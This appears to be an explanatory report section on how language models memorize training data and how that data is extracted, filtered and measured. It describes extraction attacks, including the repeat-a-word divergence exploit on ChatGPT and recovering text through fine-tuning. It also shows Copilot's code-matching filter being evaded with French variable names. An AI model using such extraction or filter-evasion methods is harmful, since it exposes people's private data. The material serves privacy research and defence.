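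### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A developer who finds a leak can block one attack without fixing the underlying flaw. In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that leaves a system open to attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. The group gives the example of a website that builds database commands out of whatever visitors type, so a visitor can type a command that deletes a table. A firewall that rejects any request containing "drop table" stops that exploit, but the site still runs what visitors type, so an attacker can delete the table in other ways.

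ChatGPT was vulnerable because it had memorized training text and could diverge from its usual chat responses. Asking it to repeat a word exploited these vulnerabilities. A developer can train the model to refuse that request, or filter it out, without changing what the model has memorized. The group later used a different exploit, fine-tuning, to recover training text.

Filtering a model's output can miss memorized text that has small changes, though it seems a more general remedy because it can catch copied text whatever prompt produced it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested a filter in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, in experiments that Nasr ran. Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the option on, it refused to complete a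 famous function from the video game *Quake*, but when the prompt used French variable names, it wrote the same function with French names and the filter let it through. Memorized text also passed the filter without such a prompt when Copilot changed capital letters or spacing, or made small mistakes.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so the team built a stricter one and tested it on GPT-Neo. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training data. If it would, the model has to choose a different token. The filter occasionally blocks a harmless sequence but never misses a listed one, and in these experiments the list held every sequence that occurred at least ten times. The filter made the output much less similar to the training text, but some near-copies still came through because the model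 could change about one token in ten and continue the passage. Ippolito and colleagues conclude that such defenses are "necessary but not sufficient".

Anyone testing a filtered system therefore has to look for near-copies. A test that counts only verbatim matches will miss the same near-copies that the filter misses, so a system could pass it while still leaking training data.

### Reducing memorization during training

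A developer can also address the vulnerability itself by making the model memorize less. Models memorize repeated text much more readily, so one method is deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data. Nasr and colleagues compared open models from the Pythia family trained with and without deduplication. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it lowered their estimate of total extractable memorization by about 5%, from 4.37 million 50-token sequences to 4.15 million. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the estimate stayed at 6.76 million. The share of output copied from the training data rose slightly in both deduplicated models.

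The group blames coarse deduplication. Removing duplicate documents, for example, would leave a software licence that recurs inside thousands of different documents. The ICLE brief reports a far larger benefit, up to an order of magnitude. Finer deduplication may well achieve that, but the Pythia results are a good reason to measure the effect in each case.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Take some unwanted outcome, such as the model reciting a particular phone number. Let *D* be the training data, and *D′* the same data with the text containing that number blanked out. The guarantee is:

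Pr(outcome | *D*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome | *D′*) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Google's VaultGemma, a base model with one billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Training on the number can therefore make VaultGemma at most about 7.4 times as likely to produce it, plus a negligible amount. A model that had never seen the number would almost never produce it, so VaultGemma should almost never produce it either. The developers achieved this by limiting how far each example could move the weights and adding random noise to every update.

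Sinha and colleagues applied differential privacy from the start of pretraining. They warn that adding it only during fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorized and can create a false sense of security. Nasr and his coauthors make much the same point about alignment tuning.

When Google tested VaultGemma on roughly a million training samples, it detected no memorization, exact or approximate. It had detected some in every earlier Gemma model. The model's privacy guarantee also applies to text that wasn't tested.

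But the guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, and it counts repeated sequences separately. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. Under the standard rule for combining such guarantees, seven copies raise the factor from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to guarantee much. The guarantee is therefore weakest for repeated text, which models memorize most.

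Differential privacy greatly reduces a model's capability. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, answered 39.8%. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), it also scored lower on factual accuracy, averaging 43.2% on one set of topics, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used an older architecture and training recipe.

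### What developers publish

Google reports memorization rates for its open Gemma models. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its researchers used the usual test for discoverable memorization, which gives a model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it produces the next 50. They also counted approximate matches that differed from the original by no more than 10%. Gemma 3 memorized much less than earlier models, and approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization.

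The researchers also ran a detector for personal information over the memorized outputs and found none. Because the detector tends to raise false alarms, this is fairly good evidence that those outputs contained no personal information, but it is not evidence about memorized text that the test failed to extract.

The Gemma 3 report's memorization section does not specify whether the researchers tested base or aligned models. The report on the first generation, *Gemma* (2024), says the pretrained (base) models had memorized some potentially personal data. Gemma 3's researchers probably tested base models too, since the test requires a model to continue raw text. Developers should state which kind of model they tested, because a low memorization rate is much more reassuring for a base model than for an aligned one.

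Counting only exact matches can also miss much of what a base model has memorized. Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, has memorized a well-known sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model is given the beginning of the sentence, its most likely continuation ends with an ellipsis instead of the book's full stop, so it fails the usual test. Yet the model writes the exact text about one time in seven, and at least 72% of its continuations are within five small edits of it.

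This example comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The probability of one exact continuation is easy to compute, but the total probability of near-copies is harder, because a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants with at most two tokens changed. Sampling would take about 100,000 attempts per passage to reliably estimate a probability of one in a thousand. The paper's method keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close to the original. It may miss some near-copies, so the total is a lower bound.

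The team applied several standards to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

| What counts as extraction | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| The most likely continuation is exact | 0.61% |
| The most likely continuation is within five edits | 1.62% |
| The exact text has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance | 1.42% |
| Texts within five edits have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance in total | 2.57% |

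The measured rate is about four times as high under the broadest standard as under the strictest. Near-copies explain only part of the increase, since allowing for less likely continuations more than doubles the rate by itself. The extra matches are unlikely to be false alarms, because the rate stayed near zero for Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended. The gap between the usual test and the broader one also widened with model size, so counts of exact matches may be most misleading for the largest models.

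### How large is the privacy risk?

In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) call verbatim regurgitation of pretraining data "overrated". They argue that models rarely memorize text that appears only a few times in their training data, and that people face more immediate dangers. Companies leak stored conversations, as when more than 370,000 chats with xAI's Grok became publicly searchable. Software agents with access to private files can be tricked into passing them on. Chatbots can also collect scattered facts about a person. One found the name of someone's pet cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions.

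They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, while only 2.0% dealt with leaks through agents. This is good evidence that research on leaks through agents is thin, but it doesn't measure how much harm each kind of leak causes. Their claim that regurgitation poses no significant copyright risk now looks much weaker, because Mireshghallah has since co-authored *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which fine-tuned models reproduced long passages from books.

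Stout argues that memorization is rare and concentrated in repeated or highly predictable text. He says that people with a large online presence are the most exposed, and that a model is unlikely to reproduce a private person's details if they appeared only once. Nasr and colleagues also found heavily duplicated passages easier to extract, which supports his point about repetition.

His figures for the rarity of extraction are less convincing. He cites an early study of GPT-2 that confirmed 604 extractions among 600,000 outputs, a rate of about 0.1%. But the researchers had to verify matches by hand, so the number partly reflects how much they could check. Carlini, who led that study, says it aimed to show that GPT-2 could violate the privacy of at least some of its training data. When Nasr's group later searched a billion tokens of GPT-2 output automatically, they found 165,628 distinct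 50-token sequences from the web, many of them presumably overlapping.

Stout also cites the 2023 paper for the claim that memorized text makes up "well below 1%" of chat models' output, even under special attacks. That figure is correct for ChatGPT under ordinary prompting, but under the divergence attack the rate was around 3%, and over 5% in the group's strongest configuration.

The personal data found in 2023 is harder to dismiss. It belonged to dozens of people and appeared in 16.9% of the outputs tested. Stout warns that chatbots often invent such details, but in 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, the group found details that matched its web collection.

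The group confirmed leaks by finding the text on the web, so everything it confirmed this way was already public. Leaking public text usually does less harm than leaking private text, but it can still matter. For example, someone who deletes a phone number from a website cannot delete it from a model. Public text also contains secrets people posted by mistake. Mireshghallah and Li cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one web archive used for training.

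Private data enters training by other routes, such as hospital records or users' conversations with a chatbot. Mireshghallah and Li report that by late 2025, all the major providers they reviewed trained on consumer conversations unless users opted out. Developers often use such data in fine-tuning, where small datasets and repeated passes make memorization more likely, and Mireshghallah and Li agree that this risk is real. The 2023 experiments did not measure it, and outsiders would struggle to, because they have no copy of the private text to compare with the model's output. The developer has a copy, but the public still depends largely on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily, according to Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026).
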